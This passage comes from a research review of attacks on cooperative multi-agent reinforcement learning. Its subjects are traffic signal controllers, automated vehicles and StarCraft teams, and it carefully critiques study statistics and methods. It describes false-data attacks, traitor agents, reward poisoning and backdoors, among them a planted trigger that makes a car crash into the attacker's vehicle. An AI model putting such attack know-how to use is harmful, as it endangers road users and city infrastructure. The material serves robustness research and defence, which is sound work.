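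The table gives waiting times in seconds, averaged over eight SUMO simulations. The overall average covers the whole network, while the last two columns cover only the controlled lanes, so the overall average can fall outside the range of those two columns.

| Report from the northern approach | Overall, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Overall, up to 20 | Northern approach, up to 10 | Other approaches, up to 10 |
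|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random inflation | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Inflation chosen with the surrogate | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 |

Always reporting the maximum did at least as much damage as the surrogate. In a separate comparison over ten simulations, an attacker that could read the controller's parameters but could only inflate its own queue raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the surrogate. When an attacker with the same access could change all 16 numbers in either direction, the average reached 56.4 seconds. The attacker's knowledge therefore matters much less here than what it can change, because an attacker that can only add vehicles has little to learn about how to add them.

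Saleh and colleagues conclude that unstructured inflation fails because it spreads the budget instead of concentrating it. The number of vehicles added may be enough to explain the failure. If the random numbers are uniformly distributed between zero and the limit, random inflation with a limit of 20 adds ten vehicles on average. It produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, about the same as the attacks that could add at most ten. In Monaco, too, other vehicles waited equally long whether the colluders always claimed five vehicles or claimed five on average.

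The change in signal timing explains which vehicles waited longer. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, the northern approach's share of green rose from 46% to 66%. The controller also changed phase less often, so time lost to yellow fell from 25% to 16%. This increased the intersection's total green time, but the extra time didn't go to the vehicles that needed it. As in the queue example, the northern approach gained very little from its extra green. Its wait was already short and fell by half a second under the surrogate attack, while the wait elsewhere more than quadrupled. A selfish driver on the northern approach would have done best with random inflation, which halved the wait there.

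Saleh and colleagues compared the learned controller with a fixed-time plan, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The learned controller kept waits shorter than that in every test where the attacker inflated the queue on a single approach, and did worse only when the attacker could rewrite all its data. A city that switched to this fixed plan to guard against false queues would therefore make drivers wait longer than the attack would. A better fixed plan would narrow the gap, as would an attack during heavier traffic. When Saleh and colleagues raised demand by 20%, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 8.3 seconds without an attack, but the wait with up to 20 false vehicles per lane stayed about the same, at 26.3 seconds.

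The controller in the table was more fragile than most. Five others, trained the same way from different random starts, had an average wait of 5.4 seconds, which rose to 11.9 seconds with up to ten false vehicles per lane. All five got worse, and their average waits rose to between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds.

Saleh and colleagues describe the weakest effective attacker as a single compromised vehicle, but their threat model requires more than that. The attack reports ten false vehicles in each of two lanes, and they explicitly do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could appear as 20. The attacker must either control the node that reports for the whole approach or hold many false identities. The attack would also be harder if the system checked whether reported queues grew faster than vehicles could arrive. Saleh and colleagues propose such a check but leave it for later work.

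### Tampering with the signals' own data

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) applies two attacks also used in the StarCraft experiments, the fast gradient sign method and the saliency method. The tests covered single intersections and networks, with and without access to the controller's parameters. The project summary, *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2022), reports more congestion in both cases but gives no figures for delay.

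The saliency method had to change at least 40% of the features before it misled a signal. A driver who can affect only one approach could not change that many. For the Cologne signal, 40% would mean seven of the 16 numbers, while the attack by Saleh and colleagues changes two. But the two attacks have different aims. Haydari and colleagues pick a phase at random and try to make the controller choose it, which may require hiding a real queue as well as faking one.

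Their defence looks for small, persistent anomalies. A network learns to reproduce normal observations, and a running total of its errors sets off an alarm once enough slight deviations accumulate. They combine this with two other sequential detectors and report that the combination detected attacks better than any other method they tried. The results don't include an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it.

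Stern and Kiani attacked all four signals at once, using random noise instead of gradients. They altered the vehicle counts that each signal received by adding a random number from a normal distribution whose mean set the strength of the attack. In off-peak traffic, the number of stopped vehicles grew with the strength of the attack. At peak hours, the signals couldn't keep traffic stable even without an attack. They still did better than a fixed-time plan when unattacked, and their performance worsened under attack.

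These signals trained on only 100 minutes of simulated traffic (ten episodes of 200 three-second steps), compared with about 278 hours for the Cologne controller. A longer-trained controller might withstand the same noise better. Stern expects learned controllers to reach real signals sooner or later, according to CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, so no one can yet test these attacks on a deployed controller.

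An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a traffic signal's controller before deployment. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, a 2023 study, the trigger is an unusual way of driving near the intersection, after which the controller no longer takes every vehicle's waiting time into account.

### Vehicles as agents

Automated vehicles can also form a team. Each vehicle observes its own speed, the gaps to its neighbours and their speeds, then chooses whether to accelerate, brake or change lanes. In a platoon, vehicles follow one another closely and try to keep their gaps steady. At a merge, they must decide which goes first. A shared reward can favour a high average speed, smooth driving and no collisions.

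Vehicles are more tightly coupled than traffic signals, because each one reacts to the vehicle ahead within about a second. Suppose that each driver brakes 10% harder than the driver in front. The tenth driver behind the first then brakes $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times as hard as the first. If each brakes 10% less hard instead, the tenth brakes only about 0.35 times as hard, and the disturbance dies out. One vehicle that damps such waves can therefore help everyone behind it, but it can also harm them if an attacker has tampered with it beforehand.

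*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the traffic simulator SUMO to model a circular road 230 metres long with 21 vehicles per lane. Only one vehicle has a learned policy. A standard model of human driving controls the others, so this is not a cooperative team, though the learned vehicle's reward depends on the speeds of all vehicles. Without the learned policy, waves of braking and accelerating form by themselves. After it is switched on, traffic becomes smooth within about 50 seconds, at 3.8 metres per second.

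They then planted a backdoor by retraining the controller on 80,000 normal samples and 800 with a trigger. The trigger is a combination of the automated vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The attacker drives the vehicle ahead and can produce this combination by slowing slightly. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one.

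In the congestion attack, the vehicle ahead slowed to 3.64 metres per second. The backdoored vehicle braked at 2.1 metres per second squared and accelerated again five seconds later, whereas the clean controller would have sped up gently. Within about 25 seconds of the trigger, waves had spread around the ring and some vehicles had stopped. One compromised vehicle, less than 5% of the traffic, had brought back the congestion it was meant to prevent. The effect could be weaker on an open road, where vehicles leave, because a wave on a ring returns to where it started.

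In the second attack, the backdoored vehicle hits the attacker's car from behind, so that the attacker can claim insurance money. The numbers from one run show how little time it takes. The automated vehicle drove at 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind a car doing 2.23. At that difference in speed it gains 1.76 metres in a second. The backdoor made it accelerate at 0.78 metres per second squared, which adds

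$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.78\cdot 1^2=0.39\ \text{metres},$$

for a total of 2.15. The simulated crash came one second after the trigger. The clean controller braked at 2.98 metres per second squared in the same situation, and at that rate it would have matched the other car's speed after closing only about half a metre.

The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations, each of which started from different conditions. With only 20 trials, the true crash rate could still be as low as about 86%. On a two-lane ring, the crash completely blocked one lane and set off traffic waves in the other. Activation clustering and spectral signatures failed to separate the triggers from normal samples, and they later failed on the backdoored StarCraft agent too.

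The ring shows that one vehicle's behaviour can disrupt vehicles far behind it. It can't show how a learned platoon or a team that merges by agreement would respond, because the other drivers have no learned policies to mislead. Learned teammates might damp the wave better than the simulated drivers do, or they might rely on each other and follow more closely, which would leave them less room to brake.

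### Does one bad intersection spread congestion?

According to the equations for neighbouring queues, one compromised signal can harm the next in several ways. To show that this happens, an experiment has to compromise one signal and measure delay at the others. The table compares the studies on these two points.

| Study | Where the attacker intervenes | What it shows about neighbouring intersections |
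|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | One approach of a single intersection | There are none |
| Qu and colleagues | Any of 30 signals that a colluding vehicle approaches | Only averages over the whole network |
| Stern and Kiani | All four signals | The effects of the four attacks can't be separated |
| Haydari and colleagues | Single intersections and networks | More congestion, with no figures by intersection |

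None of these experiments isolates the effect of one compromised signal in a network of learned ones. The Monaco result comes closest, because 6% of vehicles lengthened other vehicles' trips by 13%. But the colluding vehicles drove all over the city, so the delay could have arisen separately at each signal they passed.

The closest measurement of how congestion spreads between intersections comes from a conventional system. *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack* reports a simulation of four intersections in which a sudden change in traffic could congest one intersection and then its neighbours. With a conventional planning algorithm, the congestion took 59 minutes on average to clear. However, it started with a change in real traffic, and a learned policy may pass congestion on differently from a planner that calculates its timing.

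A compromised signal could also affect others through messages and shared rewards. Signals trained with MA2C send each other information, so a false queue at one might influence a neighbour before any vehicle arrives there. Stern and Kiani found fewer stopped vehicles under attack when they combined the signals' rewards locally rather than over the whole network. All four signals received false data, so this doesn't show how far the influence of a single one reaches.

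A direct test could feed false data to one signal in a grid, record the queues at all the others, and then repeat the run with that signal on a fixed-time plan. The fixed-time signal would correspond to the idle agent in the earlier comparison between losing a team member and having teammates misled. Any delay at neighbouring signals beyond that in the fixed-time run would be active harm from the attack, separate from the loss of one adaptive signal.

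Such a test could also show whether training for unusual traffic helps. A misbehaving signal affects its neighbours like an unusual pattern of demand, with too few vehicles at first and too many later. Pei and colleagues trained their nine Athens signals further on the mixtures of demand that an estimator predicted would be worst for them. The follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), reports that such training prevented queues from growing without limit and carried over to traffic patterns not used in training. Their adverse patterns came from demand, not from a compromised neighbour, which could time its releases of vehicles to suit the attacker.

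## Comparing training algorithms under the same attacks

Each traffic study attacked its own controller in its own way, so the results can't show whether some training algorithms produce more robust teams than others. A few researchers have tested this by running the same attacks on teams trained with different algorithms. In the best-known comparison, the choice of algorithm affected robustness when the attacker altered observations, but hardly at all when it took over an agent.

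### QMIX and MAPPO under three attacks

Guo and colleagues built MARLSafe, a set of three tests, and ran it on QMIX and MAPPO teams on two maps, 2s3z and 11m (eleven Marines a side). One test altered observations with the gradient sign attack described earlier, another gave the attacker control of the team's first agent (a Stalker on 2s3z), and the third flipped the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in every training episode.

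| Map | Algorithm | No attack | Altered observations | One traitor | Flipped rewards in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.25% | 0% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues write that altered observations reduced the win rates of both QMIX and MAPPO to below 15%, but in their table only the QMIX teams fell that far. The MAPPO team on 2s3z still won about two-thirds of its games.

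The observation test probably altered every agent's input. The plural wording noted earlier suggests this, as do the replays, in which the whole team's actions became chaotic. Some doubt remains because one sentence mentions misleading "the attacked agent" and the formula has no index showing which agents it covers. For the takeover, however, Guo and colleagues state that the attacker controls one agent. If the observation attack did reach every agent, the gap between QMIX and MAPPO applies to teams whose sensors all fail at once and may not apply to a team with one compromised member.

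The reward test affects the whole team as well. Guo and colleagues report that the poisoned teams learned to flee. This fits QMIX on 11m, which lost only 2.09 Marines per game and did no damage, but not MAPPO on the same map, which lost all eleven Marines in every game.

That MAPPO team seems to have learned to wound enemies without killing them. It earned a reward of 5.89, or about 237 points before scaling, while killing only 0.16 enemies per game. Nearly all of those points must have come from damage, which amounted to almost half the enemy's total health. The flipped rewards would explain this, because kills and victories bring the largest rewards and so are the most likely to turn into penalties, while small wounds still earn points.

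The same rule could teach an untrained team not to fight at all. In a 60-step game, the attack flips the six highest rewards, so a team that does damage at only five steps would receive a penalty for every hit. Two of the four poisoned teams ended with a reward of exactly zero.

### What 32 games can show

Every win rate in the table comes from 32 games, so a reported 0% is compatible with a true win rate $p$ of almost 9%, the solution to $(1-p)^{32}=0.05$. To bring this bound below 1%, a team would have to lose 299 games in a row. The next table gives approximate 95% ranges for the other results. These ranges allow for error in both directions, so the upper limit for zero wins is 11% instead of 9%.

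| Wins in 32 games | Reported win rate | Range for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–11% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 2–20% |
| 3 | 9.38% | 3–24% |
| 10 | 31.25% | 18–49% |
| 21 | 65.62% | 48–80% |

Guo and colleagues infer from the two QMIX wins on 11m that QMIX resists a traitor better than MAPPO. But if the two teams were equally good and won two games between them, both wins would go to the same team about half the time. An experimenter would need around 210 games per team to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 6% from one of 1%.

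The other measurements also favor MAPPO. With a traitor on the team, MAPPO killed an average of 6.31 enemies per game on 11m, compared with 4.81 for QMIX, and 2.13 on 2s3z, compared with 1.34. MAPPO also earned more reward on both maps. Guo and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages, so they don't show that MAPPO is better against traitors, but they don't support the claim for QMIX either.

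Luck in individual battles can't explain the results of the observation test. If the two teams on 11m were equally good, a split of ten wins to none would occur less than one time in a thousand, and the split of 21 to three on 2s3z is even less likely. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Guo and colleagues don't say how many teams they trained. Suppose that win rates under attack vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $S$ runs per algorithm and $G$ games per run, the standard error of the difference between two algorithms is

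$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}\Big(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{G}\Big)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 16 points when units crashed at random. With $\sigma=0.16$, $p=0.5$, one run and 32 games, the standard error of the difference between two teams is 26 points. Two teams trained with the same algorithm would then differ by at least 31 points, the gap on 11m, more than a fifth of the time, and by at least 56 points, the gap on 2s3z, about one time in thirty. MAPPO's advantage is therefore probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the number of games suggests.

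The formula also shows that adding runs reduces the error more effectively than adding games to each run. With five runs per algorithm and 32 games per run, the standard error is 11.6 points. Playing 500 games per run lowers it only to 10.2, while using ten runs of 32 games lowers it to 8.2. An experimenter would need about 14 runs per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points.

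### Thirteen disturbances in eighteen tasks

A far larger 2025 empirical study by Li and colleagues compares MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO in which every agent has its own network. It excludes QMIX, VDN and QTRAN because most of the tasks need continuous actions.

The study covers 18 tasks. In six, simulated robot hands handle objects, and in another six, quadrotors fly in formation. Three involve power networks in which 6 to 38 agents regulate the voltage. The last three involve traffic. One has signals on a five-by-five grid, and the other two have a line of vehicles that adjust their speeds to a leader. Li and colleagues call these environments "real-world" because they are based on real robots or real data, but the tests ran in simulators. The study leaves out the traffic task modelled on Monaco because its intersections have different observations and actions.

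The abstract mentions over 82,620 experiments, a figure that counts every evaluation separately. Five random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 variants of the training settings give about 3,060 trained teams, with 27 evaluations each. The whole study took around 230,000 GPU hours.

Twelve of the thirteen disturbances combine a channel, a method and a number of agents.

| Channel | Methods | Agents disturbed |
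|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; gradient attack at each step; attack trained to lower long-term reward | All agents, or one |
| Actions | Random action; worst action at each step; policy trained to lower long-term reward | All agents, or one |

The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment, for example the number of obstacles or the demand for electricity. Li and colleagues test each team without a disturbance and under each of the thirteen. They also start an episode from the state each disturbance produced, with the disturbance switched off. They define robustness as the reward under disturbance and resilience as the reward after it. An attacker who briefly controls one agent could do lasting harm to a team that is robust but not resilient.

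The main text sets the strength at 0.1 when a disturbance hits all agents and at 0.2 when it hits one. For actions, a strength of 0.2 would mean the attacker replaces a fifth of the compromised agent's choices. But the appendix describes the trained policy as controlling a single agent with probability 1, which is a full takeover. The study's figures for that disturbance are hard to interpret without knowing which description is right.

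Li and colleagues found no significant difference in overall robustness or resilience among MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were disturbed. Guo and colleagues also found MAPPO stronger only when observations were disturbed, although they compared it with QMIX.

Teams that performed well without a disturbance also tended to perform well under a mild one, but this link weakened as disturbances did more damage. A high score in normal play is therefore a poor guide to how well a team will perform under the most damaging attacks.

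### Whether robustness carries over

Li and colleagues also ask whether a team that withstands one disturbance withstands others. They computed the correlation between every pair of disturbances across the trained teams. Disturbances in different channels (observations, actions and the environment) were less strongly correlated than different methods of disturbing the same channel. The correlations between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them also differed from the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't carry over from one channel to another, or between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents.

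The evidence is stronger for the channels than for the number of agents. The statistical tests seem to count each correlation twice. Twelve disturbances give 66 different pairs, but the test that compares one agent with all agents has 144 data points, the full twelve-by-twelve table, including each disturbance's correlation with itself. Removing the duplicates would lower the test statistic for robustness from 4.36 to about 2.3, below the roughly 4.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. The corresponding statistic for the channels would fall from 9.53 to about 4.7 and remain significant.

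These tests also show only that some correlations are lower than others, not that the correlations are zero, although Li and colleagues describe the disturbances as "uncorrelated".

The attacks on one agent and on all agents can also differ in total size. In a team of two, disturbing both agents at strength 0.1 adds up to the same amount as disturbing one at 0.2. In the power network with 38 agents, disturbing every agent at 0.1 adds up to 19 times as much as disturbing one at 0.2. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between the two attacks' effects.

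Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO, the defence from the Byzantine-robustness paper, as a method that withstands disturbed actions but not disturbed observations. The Byzantine-robustness paper reports the opposite result, as described earlier.

### When the settings matter more than the algorithm

Every training algorithm has settings that the experimenter must choose, such as the learning rate, network size and amount of exploration. Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of setting had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm.

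A single change altered robustness by up to 1,123%. The percentages can be this large because they are relative to the gap between a team trained with the default settings and an untrained team, and that gap can be very small under attack. For example, if an untrained team earns 10 points, the default team earns 12 and a team with another setting earns 32, the new setting adds 20 points to the default team's score. That is ten times the default team's 2-point advantage over no training, so it counts as a 1,000% improvement.

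The study recommends a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor, and more exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO. It advises against two common techniques: generalised advantage estimation, which smooths the estimate of how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. It also recommends Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal where standard ReLU passes on none.

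Some of this advice does not hold when the settings are combined. In a regression on the best combination for each task, Leaky ReLU and switching off generalised advantage estimation both had negative weights. The significance tests for single settings also seem to overstate the evidence by treating a team's normal performance, robustness and resilience as three independent observations, although the study finds that they are related.

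Another recommendation, early stopping, requires developers to know which attack to expect. During training, Li and colleagues repeatedly measured performance with and without disturbances and kept the version with the highest combined score. That version can't have a lower combined score than the final version, so the comparison favours early stopping by design.

With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures probably overestimate future gains, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures. The settings also helped ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, which is better evidence that they work beyond the teams used to choose them.

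Sharing one network among the agents generally made the teams less robust, and Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when teammates misbehave. In StarCraft, however, sharing improved normal performance. On the 3m map, a MAPPO team that was not under attack earned a reward of 18.62 with a shared network and 11.58 without one. A StarCraft team without a shared network might therefore do worse under attack simply because it had learned to play less well.

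### Six methods with one compromised agent

The Byzantine-robustness paper by Li and colleagues is more directly about a single compromised agent. It tests EIR-MAPPO, RMAAC, ordinary MADDPG and MAPPO, M3DDPG, and EAR-MAPPO. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that trains against small worst-case changes in actions, and EAR-MAPPO trains against takeovers without estimating which agents are compromised.

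Each method faced four kinds of attack. The attacker took over an agent with a policy trained against that team, took it over with a policy trained against a different method, made it act at random, or altered its observations by up to 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 per feature. With five training runs per method, a team of four agents faced 20 attacks of each kind.

Averaged over these attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81% more than the other methods in the matrix game, 5.88% more in the food-gathering task and 25.45% more in StarCraft. Without an attack, it performed about as well as MAPPO.

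The two ordinary algorithms failed in different ways when the attacker took over a Marine. In the MADDPG team, two loyal Marines followed the traitor away. The MAPPO team had never learned to concentrate its fire or to pull wounded Marines back. It may not have needed these skills, because it trained with four Marines against three. By the square law, four Marines would beat three equally strong opponents with 2.6 left. Once one turns traitor, the other three face an even fight that requires those skills.

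MADDPG and M3DDPG ran on different code from the other methods, with network layers of 256 units instead of 128, and in StarCraft they used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95. The appendix lists these differences, although Li and colleagues say that all the methods used the same code, network structure and settings. Because of the differences, the comparison among the MAPPO-based methods is more reliable than the one between MAPPO and MADDPG.

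### Whether centralised training explains the difference

Guo and colleagues suggest that MAPPO withstood altered observations better because of the centralised part of its training. They reason that QMIX and MAPPO give their agents the same kind of network, so the difference must come from training, where QMIX uses a mixing network and MAPPO uses a critic. Neither the mixing network nor the critic operates during a battle, so they could affect the outcome only through what the agents' networks had learned.

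But QMIX and MAPPO differ in other ways that could produce the gap. QMIX learns from a store of old experience, while MAPPO learns from recent games. They also explore differently, and their networks have different outputs.

Another plausible explanation is that the two algorithms' networks output different quantities. A QMIX network estimates the value of each action, and two actions often have nearly the same value because the team can make up for one bad step. In the earlier Stalker example, the values were 12.0 and 11.9, so shifting one relative to the other by just over 0.1 would change its choice. MAPPO's network outputs probabilities, and training can keep raising the probability of the better action even if its advantage is small. If one action reaches 99% and another has 1%, the scores behind those probabilities differ by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. This larger gap doesn't prove that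 MAPPO is harder to mislead, because its scores may also respond more strongly to a change in the input.

Results from the other attacks fit this explanation better than the idea that the mixing network is responsible. VDN has no mixing network, yet VDN and QMIX teams won about equally few games when Fang and colleagues triggered their backdoor, while MAPPO teams won 13 to 18%. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN teams also did almost equally badly under Hu and Zhang's sparse attack on the Colossus. However, neither experiment altered the compromised agent's observations as Guo and colleagues did, and the backdoor may have been harder to plant in a MAPPO agent.

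In their 2025 study, Li and colleagues also credit a centralised critic for MAPPO's and HAPPO's robustness to disturbed observations. This can't explain the two algorithms' advantage over MADDPG, which also has one. Li and colleagues suggest that the random noise MADDPG adds to its actions throughout training helps it cope with disturbed actions. But when they varied the amount of noise, the effect depended on the task.

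An experimenter could test the hypothesis directly by comparing two sets of teams and changing only the centralised part within each set. The first set would include teams trained with VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone. The second would include teams trained with two versions of MAPPO, one whose critic sees the full state and one whose critic sees only the agent's own observations. Under the same perturbation, teams within each set should differ if the centralised part matters, while the largest gap should be between the two sets if the outputs matter.

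Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, use part of this design by making the same change to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. Their teams prepare for an environment that differs from the one in training. In one version, the environment behaves normally with probability $1-\rho$ and as badly as possible with probability $\rho$. Since the worst outcome counts as zero, the training target becomes

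$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\mathbf u'}Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau',\mathbf u')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 10% of an immediate one, compared with 82% under the ordinary target. Qu and colleagues report that their versions did better than the ordinary algorithms in a building's heating and cooling system and in StarCraft when test conditions differed from training.

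Those tests changed the environment rather than giving an attacker control of an agent. The method could in principle prepare a team for an attacker who occasionally overrides an agent's action, because the next state then follows the normal rules most of the time. But for a permanent takeover, $\rho$ would have to be 1, which would reduce the discount factor to zero and make the team plan only for the next reward.

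### What a sound comparison must hold fixed

The teams should be equally good before the attack, and equal win rates aren't enough to establish this. A team that wins every game with one survivor and a team that wins every game with nine both score 100%, but the first comes closer to losing. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the QMIX and MAPPO teams each lost 0.84 units per game on 2s3z without an attack. On 11m, the QMIX team had slightly more survivors. MAPPO's better results under altered observations therefore don't come from a larger margin of victory. Experimenters could match teams more closely by also testing them against an enemy strong enough that neither team wins every game.

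Experimenters need to tune the algorithms with equal care. If they tune one for the task and leave the other at its default settings, the results may reflect the tuning instead of the algorithms. The 2025 study suggests that tuning can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm does.

The attacker must also make the same effort against each team. For a takeover, that means using the same learning method, number of practice games and number of training attempts. Li and colleagues trained all their takeover attackers with PPO, regardless of which method had trained the team. Even with equal effort, an attacker may learn faster against one team than another, so its learning curve should level off against each team before the results are compared. Because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, the strongest of several attempts is more informative than the average.

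To compare algorithms fairly under observation attacks, the experimenter should try several attacks on each one, all with the same perturbation budget, and compare the worst results. The gradient sign method takes a single step, and a team that withstands it may still lose to an attack that takes several steps within the same budget. Lowering the score of the preferred action may also work better on one kind of output than on the other.

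The choice of which agent to compromise can also change the ranking. On 2s3z, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker control of a Stalker, but one algorithm might depend more on its Stalkers and another on its Zealots. Researchers can avoid this problem by attacking each agent in turn and reporting both the average result, which describes an attacker who can't choose which agent to compromise, and the worst result, which describes one who can.
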